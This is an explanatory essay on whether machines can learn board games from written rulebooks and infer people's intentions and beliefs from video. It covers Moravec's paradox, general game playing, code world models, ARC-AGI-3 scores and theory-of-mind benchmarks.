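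Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea that reasoning was the easy part to automate a "myth" in 1983, five years before Moravec's best-known statement of it in *Mind Children*. Newell thought the idea grew out of a split between researchers who worked on recognising patterns and those who worked on solving problems. The two groups had separated almost completely by 1965, and the problem solvers considered recognition tasks intellectually shallow. Unequal resources may also distort the comparison. An article quoted in the forum thread *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the lag in robotics to them.

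Narayanan also cites computer vision, which people gave as an example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The improvement is good evidence against assuming that a hard problem will stay hard, but weak evidence against Moravec's order, since Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov 15 years earlier.

Some readers defended Moravec's paradox in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. One replied that it was never meant to cover all tasks, only to describe the irony that chess is trivial for a computer while filling a dishwasher is not. That may well be true, but then the paradox can't be used to forecast whether a new task will be easy or hard for a computer, because it only describes selected examples.

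Another reader offered a better defence, based on information. A chess position fits into 32 bytes (four bits for each of the 64 squares), whereas no practical amount of storage could fully describe a flower. Robots are hard to build because physical reality is so much richer than a board. This argument replaces Moravec's evolutionary explanation with something close to the simulator argument. But nine numbers describe the motion of a table tennis ball quite well (three each for position, velocity and spin), so in this respect a rally is much more like chess than like a flower.

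A third reader complained that "hard" means several things, and that football is difficult for most people to learn. This is a serious problem for applying the paradox to sport. Hitting a ball back over a net is easy for people, but beating someone who has trained for ten years is very hard, so it isn't obvious whether a match against an elite player counts as easy or hard under the paradox.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the more modest claim that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for machines. This is easier to defend, but it mostly means that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, which doesn't justify reversing the human ranking.

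### The ages of children

Brooks proposed four targets for AI research: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A two-year-old can recognise an oddly shaped chair and see that a rock could be used as a seat. A four-year-old can follow a conversation among several people without being told who each remark is for. A six-year-old can shape their hand for an object before touching it, tie shoelaces and eat with chopsticks.

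For the eight-year-old, Brooks describes the false-belief task. A child watches someone see a toy elephant in Box A and leave the room. The experimenter then moves the elephant to Box B, and the child has to say where the person will look when they return. The right answer is Box A, because the person doesn't know about the move. Brooks also includes using people's actions to work out what they want, which is very close to the question about Mark.

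If language stands for board games and dexterity for sport, Brooks's ages put games first, sport second and reading intentions last. But these abilities only loosely match the milestones. Most four-year-olds can't read, as Brooks notes, and no ordinary six-year-old beats a trained table tennis player. People could probably answer the question about Mark at the youngest age, learn a game from its rulebook later, and win the table tennis match last.

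Machines also seem unlikely to acquire skills in the order children do. *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* argues that modelling a child of two to five may be a crucial stage towards an adult mind. That would be a good reason to expect the same order if later skills had to build on earlier ones. But Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without any of a toddler's abilities, and by Moravec's reasoning, machines should acquire those abilities last.

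Brooks can answer that Deep Blue showed performance on one task, not general competence. He wants people to judge his targets after long interaction with a system, and refuses to tie them to tests because researchers might game them. That is sensible, but it leaves the targets without resolution criteria. Brooks presents all four as things to work on now, and doesn't claim that machines will reach them in order of age.

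The table shortens the three abilities to "games", "intentions" and "sport".

| Argument | Predicted order | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible moves | Intentions, games, sport | One method masters small and huge games alike |
| Simulator and score | Games, sport, intentions | A machine reads intentions well before robots win at sport |
| Recorded human data | Games, intentions, sport | Robots win at sport, with little human data, before machines read intentions |
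| Moravec's paradox | Games, then sport and intentions much later | Sport or intentions arrive before games, or soon after |
| Child development (Brooks's ages) | Games, sport, intentions | A machine has a later skill but lacks the earlier ones |

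## Can a machine learn a board game from its written rules?

Most arguments about difficulty suggest that machines will learn board games from written rules before they gain the other two abilities. But AlphaZero got the rules of chess as code that listed the legal moves and recognised checkmate, whereas someone opening a new game has only the rule booklet.

To learn a board game from its written rules, a machine has to understand them well enough to say what position follows from a move, make only legal moves for a whole game, and play well. The game must also be absent from its training data. A machine can have some of these skills and lack others. A program that picks at random from a correct list of legal moves never breaks a rule but rarely wins. An LLM trained on thousands of chess games may open sensibly even if somebody has changed the rules in its prompt.

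### Rules in logic and rules in manuals

Researchers at Stanford proposed general game playing to test programs on games unknown to their programmers. The program receives the rules at run time in the game description language (GDL), a formal logic. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) describes a GDL file as containing facts, such as which piece stands on which square, and rules for deriving further facts. Some rules define the legal moves, and others determine what is true after a move. In noughts and crosses, for example, one rule says that a column is complete if all three of its cells hold the same symbol.

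GDL carries nothing over from one position to the next, so after each move the rules have to produce the whole new position, including the pieces that the move didn't affect. Any fact that no rule produces is false.

Once a game's rules are written in formal logic, a program that applies them correctly can list every legal move and start a tree search straight away, even if the game is unfamiliar. General game players have done this for about twenty years, but a person has had to read the rulebook and write the logic first.

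A few researchers tried teaching programs to play games from ordinary language before LLMs made this common. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2011), Branavan, Silver and Barzilay had a program play the strategy computer game Civilization II with the help of the game's manual. By playing, the program learned which sentences were useful in which situations. The game's software enforced the rules, so the program used the manual for strategic advice.

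Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette came closer to rule reading in *RTFM* (2020). Their agent moved around a small grid and had to defeat the right monster with the right item. A short text explained which items worked against which monsters. These pairings changed from game to game, so memorising them was useless. The agent coped with combinations it had not met in training, but only within this one kind of game and after a great deal of practice at it.

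### Two ways to use a language model

The simplest way to use an LLM is to give it the rules and the game so far, then ask for the next move. Software plays the move if it is legal and sends back the opponent's reply. The LLM has to keep track of the position, find a legal move and look ahead, all by producing text. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, report that this leads to frequent illegal moves and shallow play.

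Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead have the LLM translate the rules into a program, which a tree search then uses to choose moves. Such a program is called a "code world model", a term from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), which argues that having an LLM predict each new state directly is costly, slow and unreliable. For board games, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions the program needs: applying a move, listing the legal moves, naming the player whose turn it is, reporting the result and showing what each player can see. If the game has hidden cards, another function has to guess a history that fits what the player has seen.

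Google DeepMind's agent works like this:

1. It plays a few complete games at random and records every position, the legal moves in it and the result.
2. The LLM receives the rules in ordinary English together with five such records, and writes the program in Python.
3. Each recorded move becomes a test. The program passes if it predicts the same new position, legal moves and rewards as the record.
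4. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the LLM, which revises the program. This continues until every test passes or the budget for LLM calls runs out.
5. During a real game, a Monte Carlo tree search simulates 1,000 continuations before each move and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. To judge a new position, it plays ten random games from there or uses a scoring function that the LLM has written.

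This agent learns from recorded games as well as the written rules. The recordings are extra help, because someone who has just bought a game has no transcripts of correct play with all the legal moves listed.

### Achi, from a paragraph to a program

Achi is a Ghanaian game related to noughts and crosses. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) includes the description from which its LLM produced an Achi program. The board has nine points connected by three rows, three columns and two diagonals. Each player has four pieces, and the players take turns placing them on empty points. Once all eight are down, a player may slide a piece along a marked line to an adjacent empty point. The first to get three in a row wins, and a player with no legal move loses.

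We can number the points like this:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

The state of the game is what stands on each point, plus whose turn it is. The program doesn't need to store whether the players are still placing pieces, because Achi has no captures and the number of empty points gives the answer. Once all eight pieces are down, exactly one point is empty, so every legal move slides a neighbouring piece into the gap:

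```
def legal_moves(board, player):
    empty = [p for p in board if board[p] is None]
    if len(empty) > 1:      # still placing pieces
        return empty
    gap = empty[0]          # now sliding
    return [p for p in neighbours[gap] if board[p] == player]
```

The program also needs a table of neighbouring points. Point 2 is next to 1, 3 and 5, but not 4, because no marked line joins 2 and 4. Treating them as neighbours would change the game. After each move, the program checks the eight possible lines. If nobody has completed one and the next player has no legal move, that player loses.

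The word "may" in the rule about sliding is ambiguous. It could mean that the player chooses which piece to slide, or that the player can decline to move at all. On the second reading, the last line of the function also has to offer a pass. Suppose it is A's turn here:

```
B . B
B A A
A A B
```

Whether A loses depends on a single word in the rules. If A has to move, only the piece in the centre can reach the gap. B then slides a piece from point 3 or 4 into the centre, completes the diagonal from 1 to 9 and wins. If A can pass, B has no winning move. If B then slides the piece from 3 into the gap, A moves from 6 to 3, completes the other diagonal and wins.

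A careful reader can work out the intended meaning: if players could always pass, they would always have a legal move, and the rule about having no legal moves would be pointless. An LLM may or may not reason the same way. If it chose the wrong reading, the tree search would find that passing was A's best option and try to pass in a real match, where that is illegal. Even an excellent search can make illegal moves, because it gets the rules only from the program.

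Recorded games would reveal this mistake, because their lists of legal moves never include a pass. They are less useful for rules that seldom apply. Of the 630 ways to arrange the eight pieces, only 8 leave the player whose turn it is unable to move in a game that isn't already over. Five random games could easily include none of these 8 positions, so a program without the rule for players who can't move could pass every test.

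### Following the rules without writing a program

Świechowski and colleagues tested whether LLMs can apply a game's rules directly. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in GDL, without translating them into English. The test therefore measures how well the models follow logic, and it doesn't establish whether they would have understood a rulebook. It also doesn't measure playing strength, because even when the models chose the moves, the moves only had to be legal.

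The study scores each answer by comparing two sets of facts, the correct one and the model's. The Jaccard index (JI) is the number of facts that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. If an Achi position consists of nine facts and the model gets one point wrong, the sets share eight facts and contain ten different ones between them, so the JI is 0.8. The stricter measure, %S, is the share of answers that are exactly right, and the Achi answer would count as a failure. The strongest of the four models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these averages:

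| Task | JI | %S |
|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 0.995 | 95.6% |
| List all legal moves | 0.963 | 83.9% |
| Give the position after five moves from the start | 0.865 | 73.4% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 0.808 | 65.3% |

Errors accumulate over several moves, but the average of 0.808 in the last row means that at least 80.8% of the answers contained five legal moves. This is because an answer with an illegal move scores zero, and no answer can score more than one. In chess, the model listed all the legal moves correctly only 15% of the time, but a player needs only one legal move per turn.

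The results for single games need even more careful interpretation, because a low score may not mean that the model completely failed to follow the game. After five moves of Connect Four, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position every time. In a small version of checkers, it did so only 5% of the time, but it was always right when the researchers gave it a position from that game and asked for the result of one move.

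The 5% mostly reflects how literally GDL treats a quirk in the game's file. The starting position includes facts about the white squares, which checkers players never use. No rule carries those facts forward, so strictly they should disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them. A person would probably keep them too, and could still play a good game of checkers.

The rules of a trading game called *farmers* lacked two rules that common sense would supply. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the gap when asked directly whether the rules had mistakes, but when simulating the game, it and the other Gemini model behaved as if the missing rules were there. That is wrong by the logic of GDL, but a reader of an imperfect rulebook has to fill gaps with common sense. The risk is that the LLM also "corrects" a rule that the designer made unusual on purpose.

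### How often is the translation right?

LLMs were unreliable at turning prose into game programs in 2025. Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Boardwalk*, asked three models to program 12 board games from descriptions in ordinary language. Six were well known, such as chess and checkers, and six were obscure, such as Kharebga and Unashogi. The researchers disguised all the games, for example by renaming noughts and crosses "Peridot" and using the letters A and V as pieces.

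Each model wrote each game three times: once freely, once to fit a standard framework called Boardwalk, and once by adapting its free version to the framework. The researchers then played the 108 programs by hand. They found no errors in 38.9% of them, and 24.1% were unplayable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 20 error-free programs out of 36 and no unplayable ones. GPT-4o had 12 error-free programs and DeepSeek-V3 had 10.

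Claude got nine of the twelve games right when it could write code freely, but only five when it had to use the framework from the start. The method described above depends on such a framework, because a tree search can only use a program whose functions have the expected form.

Many of the mistakes came from rules that apply in only one phase of a game. In several games, players first place their pieces and later win by capturing the opponent's. Programs written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often ended such games after the first move because the opponent had no pieces on the board yet. An Achi program would make the same kind of mistake if it checked only for slides, which are impossible on an empty board, and so recorded a loss for the first player.

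Other mistakes contradicted the text. Most of the checkers programs ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so. At least one program got each of these rules right, so the descriptions were usable, but Becker and colleagues concede that the wording may have been unclear. The models may also have relied on memory, since many people play checkers without compulsory captures, and a model could recognise the game under a false name and program the version it had seen most often.

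Models had only one attempt at each program. In a September 2026 paper, Li and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts to repair code that failed to compile. They collected descriptions of traditional games from Wikipedia and kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5 on six criteria, including clear rules for legal moves and for the end of the game. They built 360 games from these descriptions, including 159 card games and 30 games about making lines or connections, such as Achi.

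To check the method, the researchers applied it to 38 games for which human-written programs already existed, giving the LLM only the Wikipedia text. They then ran 10,000 simulated games and compared the legal moves from the generated and human-written programs in every position reached. The moves always matched in all 38 games.

This result is far better than Boardwalk's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 38 games include chess, Go and backgammon, and a model may have seen many programs for each of them in training, even though the prompt left out the code. Li and colleagues conclude from this check that their other 360 games are sound. That goes too far, because those games have no human-written programs to compare with and are presumably less familiar to the model. Choosing clear texts also removed many of the ambiguities that make real rulebooks hard.

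Lehrach and colleagues got correct programs for all five of their games without hidden information. Games with hidden cards were harder. After 500 calls to the LLM, the program for gin rummy still failed between a fifth and a quarter of the tests on new positions, whereas a simple form of poker had taken four or five calls. The researchers suspect the difficulty lies in gin rummy's scoring, in which a player knocks, lays out combinations, counts the leftover cards and checks whether the opponent has fewer. Many modern board games end with scoring at least as complicated.

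### From legal moves to good moves

With a correct program of a game, a machine can use more computing time to play better. In the games without hidden information, Google DeepMind's agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, although the same model had written the agent's programs. The agent also played about as well as a tree search that used each game's real code, so relying on the model's programs hardly weakened its play. It beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games overall. The exception was Hand of War, a card game that the researchers had invented.

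Gemini 2.5 Pro was often a poor opponent, however. The agent came out ahead even at gin rummy, where its program was faulty, because Gemini was very weak and a player who fails to give a valid move in time forfeits. These results show that writing a program beats asking for moves, at least with that model, but not whether either method plays well by human standards.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good play either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) confirms that the program method does better in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but finds that predicting random games accurately doesn't make a program good enough to play with. Random players rarely reach the positions that matter to good players, so an error there can go unnoticed until a strong opponent, or the tree search itself, leads the game there. Lehrach and colleagues tested their finished programs on 10,000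 further moves, some from games played by a tree search, and most programs did well. That is a stronger check, but it requires the real game, so someone with only the rulebook can't run it.

A search also needs a way to judge unfinished positions. This is trivial in Achi, where the search can follow the game to its end, but in bigger games it separates strong programs from weak ones. For each new game, Li and colleagues had an LLM write five sets of rules of thumb for judging positions, let the sets compete, and kept the winner.

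The researchers also had their general search play ten classic games against specialist programs, using rules of thumb that they had improved over many rounds. The specialists won nearly every game at medium and high settings. Even at the easiest settings, the general search scored only 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. The researchers conclude that search improves on the available knowledge but can't make up for missing knowledge.

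This is a harsh comparison for a beginner, but none of these studies includes people who have just read the same rulebook. People often misread rules, and another player usually notices the mistake. Without results from such beginners, we can't say whether an LLM that misprograms one rule in a game is doing badly.

### Did the machine already know the game?

Disguising a game's name removes the easiest clue to its identity, but a model can still recognise the game from its rules. In *Boardwalk*, well-known games accounted for 55.8% of the perfect programs, and obscure games accounted for most of the errors. The models may have remembered the well-known games, or the obscure games may be more complicated. Becker and colleagues didn't measure complexity, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

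Świechowski and colleagues better separated recognition from complexity by renaming the symbols inside the same games, which keeps the complexity constant. When they replaced the names with random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for five-move sequences fell from 73.4% to 64.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they used unrelated English words instead, the score fell to 52.3%. So the model didn't depend on recognising the game. Misleading words seem to lower scores more than meaningless ones. This is a problem for board games because a new rulebook gives many familiar words, such as "knight" or "harvest", unfamiliar meanings.

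Inventing a game is the cleanest solution. Four of Lehrach and colleagues' ten games were new, meaning that no source code for them existed on the internet. The agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in three of them, and also in the fourth, Hand of War, when it learned from records without the hidden cards. However, two of the four are generalised versions of noughts and crosses and chess, so the LLM didn't have to start from nothing. Most published board games also borrow heavily from older ones, so this may be about as much novelty as the milestone requires.

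The 360 Wikipedia games are a weaker test of novelty. They were new to the researchers' search algorithm, but an LLM's training data very probably included their Wikipedia pages. Li and colleagues use these games to compare search algorithms. They give every algorithm the same program and the same rules of thumb, so the results provide little evidence about learning a new game.

### When nobody supplies the rules

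A machine can also learn a game by trying things out. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small game-like environments that come without instructions. The machine has to discover what its actions do and what counts as success. The 2016 survey's question about novice-level play is closer to learning by trial and error than to reading a rulebook, as is an item on new video games in a bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

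AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fast in 2026. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says that people can solve all of the environments, while the best AI model at release scored 0.50%. Its post *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. Another of its posts, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports two scores for Astra on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, stores what has happened and carries out the model's actions. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for all models. For the higher score, the foundation used OpenAI features that manage what the model keeps from a long session. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web objected to this claim in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*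 (2026), and the foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models.

Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The standard harness is the right one for comparing companies' models. If the question is whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar game, any harness is fair as long as it contains no hints about the games, because the harness is part of the machine.

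Even a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that Astra can learn a game from its rulebook. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra can tell from the environment's response that a guess was wrong, but if it misread a written rule, it might not find out until an opponent objected. Still, it would be surprising if a machine that can discover rules without being told them were very bad at following written ones.

### The four skills in late 2026

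Machines have shown that they can understand short, clear rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do this for many games in 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger. Machines have also played whole games legally when an LLM correctly translated the rules into a program. LLMs that choose moves themselves are less reliable in the published results, but most of those results are for models that have since been replaced.

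Programs that learn from written rules have been shown to play well only at fairly simple games and against other programs. The best evidence on unfamiliar games comes from four that Google DeepMind's researchers invented. The results are encouraging, but the agent learned from five sample games as well as the rules.

None of these studies gave a machine a newly published game with a dozen pages of rules and diagrams, then had it play against people who were also new to the game. The milestone may well have been reached by the surveys' standard of feasibility, but it hasn't been publicly demonstrated. Doing so would take little more than a few new games, some volunteers and an evening.

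## Can a machine infer intentions and beliefs from video?

A viewer of a silent clip has to infer what people want from how they move. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict their actions. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, says it appears in children at around age three or four, while *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of four to six. Both estimates are well below eight, the age Brooks chose for his target of social understanding.

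A machine can have some of the abilities involved in inferring intentions and beliefs without having the others. Suppose a man opens a fridge, looks inside, shuts it and starts searching the cupboards. A machine that recognises actions can report that he opened a fridge. If it also infers goals, it can report that he is looking for milk. If it can attribute false beliefs, it can work out that he thought the milk was in the fridge, although his flatmate had left it on the table. If it can use that inference while interacting with him, it can tell him where the milk is before he has searched the whole kitchen.

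### Sally's marble

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known version, which works like Brooks's example of the toy elephant, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, but a child who ignores Sally's point of view will say the box.

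One scene is weak evidence, because a machine that always names the first hiding place also gets it right. A good test adds a matching story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a test built on this principle. Its 1,296 short videos, each with a matching text, show two characters from above in a small world of three rooms. Half the videos involve a false belief, and each of these is paired with a version in which the belief is true.

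In GridToM, a character who closes a door can't see anything beyond it. Realistic video often leaves it unclear what a person has seen. Li and colleagues object that in *MMToM-QA*, the test with Mark and the kitchen cabinet, the video alone doesn't show whether the person really saw a plate, so it's also unclear what that person should believe.

### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning infers a person's goal or belief by asking which one would best explain the observed actions. A planner is a program that works out what somebody with a given goal would do. Inverse planning uses it backwards, with Bayes' theorem:

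P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. P(actions | goal) is how likely these actions would be if the person had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two numbers for each goal and then divide each product by the sum of all the products. That gives P(goal | actions), the probability of the goal now that we have seen the actions.

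For example, a woman comes into a kitchen for either milk, which is in the fridge, or a glass, which is in a cabinet at the far end. She usually wants milk, so we start with a 60% probability that she wants milk and a 40% probability that she wants a glass. She walks past the fridge to the cabinet. Let's say someone who wanted milk would do this 10% of the time, and someone who wanted a glass would do it 80% of the time.

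| Goal | Before | Chance of these actions | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.38 = 16% |
| Glass | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.38 = 84% |

The same calculation can detect false beliefs. Suppose that one time in ten when the woman wants milk, she wrongly thinks it is in the cabinet. The starting probabilities are then 6% that she wants milk and is wrong about where it is, 54% that she wants milk and knows where it is, and 40% that she wants a glass. A woman with the false belief would walk to the cabinet 80% of the time, just like someone who wanted a glass. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of walking to the cabinet gives 0.048, 0.054 and 0.32. The glass is still the best guess at 76%, but the probability of the false belief has nearly doubled, from 6% to 11%. Her actions can't fully separate these two explanations, because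 she would probably walk to the cabinet in either case.

The great advantage of inverse planning is that every number here is easy to inspect and dispute. Its weakness is that somebody must first supply the possible goals and beliefs, the layout of the kitchen, and a planner that behaves roughly as people do.

### Answering from the frames

A multimodal LLM, one that accepts images or video as well as text, needs none of this preparation. Software picks frames from the video and converts them into numbers, which the network processes together with the question to produce an answer. The same model can answer questions about a kitchen or a courtroom, but its answer doesn't show whether it took the person's beliefs into account. It may also miss short events that fall between frames. In *Video-Only ToM*, for instance, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 frames per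 video.

Many recent systems combine the two methods. They use an LLM to score how well each possible goal or belief fits the actions, then combine the scores using Bayes' theorem.

### Before video: grids, infants and stories

Researchers tried to teach machines theory of mind from data before LLMs could process video. *MMToM-QA* contrasts inverse planning with ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on the movements of simulated agents in small grid worlds, and it learned to predict what an agent would do next without anyone programming how goals lead to actions.

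Two tests from 2021, AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), use a method from research on infants, who can't answer questions but look longer at events that surprise them. In a typical trial, an animated figure repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the figure goes either to that object in its new place or to the other one. A machine passes if it rates going to the other object as more surprising. AGENT uses computer-generated 3D animations with physical obstacles. Neither test covers false beliefs.

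The best-known argument about machine theory of mind concerned stories in text. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the newest LLMs could solve false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that trivial changes to the stories made the LLMs fail. In one of Kosinski's tasks, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the LLM still answered that they would expect chocolate.

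Ullman's result may mean that the LLM had memorised the usual form of these stories without understanding belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* also reports a more charitable view, that many such errors come from a poor model of the physical world. An LLM trained only on text has had no images of transparent bags to learn from, so it may not infer that the contents are visible. If this view is right, training on images should reduce these errors.

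In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and LLMs a wider set of tests, including tests of false beliefs, irony, indirect requests and faux pas. Cuzzolin reports that Meta's LLaMA2 outperformed people only on faux pas. He also finds that most researchers in this debate are sceptical.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests whether the inferences OpenAI's GPT-4o makes about mental states are consistent across two settings, one about containers and one about films. The correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs, but only 0.39 and 0.18 for the other two kinds of mental state. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result suggests that success on false-belief stories, the field's favourite test, may be weak evidence of how a model infers what people want.

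### Scores on short clips

*MMToM-QA* has 600 two-choice questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. People get 93.0% right. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 73.8% right overall, with 98.0% on belief questions and 49.7% on goal questions, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o got only 32.3% of the goal questions right, which is so far below half that it must have been making some consistent mistake.

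*MuMA-ToM* (2024) has 900 questions about pairs of people. In *MMToM-QA*, the video and the text each cover the whole scene, so it is hard to tell which one a model has used. *MuMA-ToM* splits the information between video and text, for example by describing the first half of an event in words and showing the second half on video. GPT-5.4 does better on this test than on *MMToM-QA*, scoring 85.5%, while people score 93.5%.

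Liao and colleagues use a method called PIP-ToM to raise GPT-5.4 to about human level on both tests. In one of their examples, Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin that it is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and doesn't find it. Her answer looks helpful on its own. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did, and uses only Jessica's record to judge what she believed. It multiplies a possible answer's score by a factor above 1 if the evidence supports that answer, below 1 if the evidence contradicts it, and exactly 1 if the evidence is irrelevant. It then uses Bayes' theorem to turn the scores into probabilities.

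PIP-ToM's scores don't show that a machine can watch a clip as well as a person can. The method starts from a written list of events that software has already extracted from the video and text, and it uses fixed rules for the kinds of question in these tests. Methods tailored in this way can do poorly on other tests. An inverse planning system designed for *MMToM-QA* scored 77.5% there with GPT-4o, but 33.9% on *MuMA-ToM*. PIP-ToM does well on both, so it is less narrow, but nobody knows how it would perform on an unfamiliar kind of question.

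Liu and colleagues tested models on EgoToM, a set of real videos from cameras that people wore, with multiple-choice questions about the wearer's goal, belief and next action. The models received only the video, the question and the possible answers.

| Test | People | Best model alone | With an added method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMToM-QA* | 93.0% | 73.8% (GPT-5.4) | 95.5% |
| *MuMA-ToM* | 93.5% | 85.5% (GPT-5.4) | 94.6% |
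| EgoToM, goals | 88% | 86.9% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 88.9% |
| EgoToM, beliefs | 72% | 46.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 45.3% |
| EgoToM, next actions | 78% | 42% (GPT-4-Turbo) | 37.6% |

In the EgoToM rows, the added method adjusts the inner workings of two smaller models, so their scores can improve and still be lower than the best model's.

On EgoToM, models match people at inferring goals but are far behind on beliefs and next actions. GPT-5.4's results on MMToM-QA show the reverse, so we can't conclude that either goals or beliefs are generally easier for machines. The wording of the questions probably matters a lot. People choose the official answer about a belief only 72% of the time, which suggests that some of those answers are debatable. Surprisingly, people did about as well after seeing the last 5 seconds of a video as after seeing the last 30.

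### Moving triangles

All the tests in the table show familiar rooms and objects, which offer clues besides the person's behaviour. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film without such clues, showing moving geometric shapes that most viewers described as characters with goals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models on a later version, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In some of the 20-second clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another. The models had to describe what was happening and received 0 to 5 points for the intentions in their descriptions.

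The nine models averaged 2.31 on these clips, while adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. The models came much closer to adults when one triangle only chased or followed another. They could apparently recognise a simple goal from movement, but seldom identified that one triangle was trying to influence what another thought.

This comparison is harsh on the models, because they saw each clip only as a single picture of 16 numbered frames, about 1.25 seconds apart, and much of the teasing may happen between frames. LLMs also graded the models' descriptions, whereas human raters had graded the adults'. More worryingly, when Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the average score hardly changed, even though a person coaxing someone out of a room looks very different when the film runs backwards.

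### Whole stories and films

Longer videos are harder because a person's motives can change or become clear only later. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 16,092 questions on 1,000 stories, each told in a series of pictures with text. In one story, Debbie reaches for her phone at a formal dinner, and at first curiosity is a reasonable explanation. Two pictures later the phone shows a family photograph, and since she has been sitting alone, loneliness becomes more likely.

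On the hardest kind of question in *MultivationBench*, models have to select all the motives that apply, from options based on 16 basic desires. People chose exactly the right set 63.9% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. Models usually erred by selecting too many motives. This fits Chung and colleagues' view that models fail to drop an earlier interpretation when new evidence arrives. Every model answered all the questions about a story correctly in less than 1% of the stories.

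To follow a whole film, which is also an item in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, a viewer must connect scenes that may be an hour apart. Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026), in *LF-VideoQA*, collected 6,327 questions on 94 films from 2023 or later. One is about how Logan's trust in Wade changes in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. A full answer has to include three scenes: at minute 35 Wade promises that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world, at minute 61 he admits that he isn't sure, and at minute 112 Logan sees the agency refuse.

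Each answer has to be written out, and an LLM compares it with a list of claims. Recall (R) is the share of the required claims that the answer makes. Precision (P) is the share that the answer gets right among the listed claims it either makes or contradicts. The final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is 1 for a complete and correct answer. The best model scored 0.304 on average when given the film's pictures and subtitles, and 0.505 when given the screenplay instead, so much of the difficulty lies in getting the story out of the film.

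These scores are low, but it is hard to judge how low because Shaar and colleagues did not test human viewers, who would surely forget some of the required claims too. They tested only models that anyone can download, which excludes the strongest commercial ones. An LLM wrote the questions from the screenplays. Two people checked a sample of 150, and both wanted to keep 83.3% of them, so a fair number of the questions may be flawed.

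### Does the machine use the video at all?

The main objection to these tests is that a model may score well without using the video, because the dialogue reveals the answer or the wrong options sound implausible. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about MoMentS, a 2025 test that uses clips from short films, in which faces, speech and music all provide clues. Researchers can test the objection with an ablation, in which they remove one source of information and see how far the score falls.

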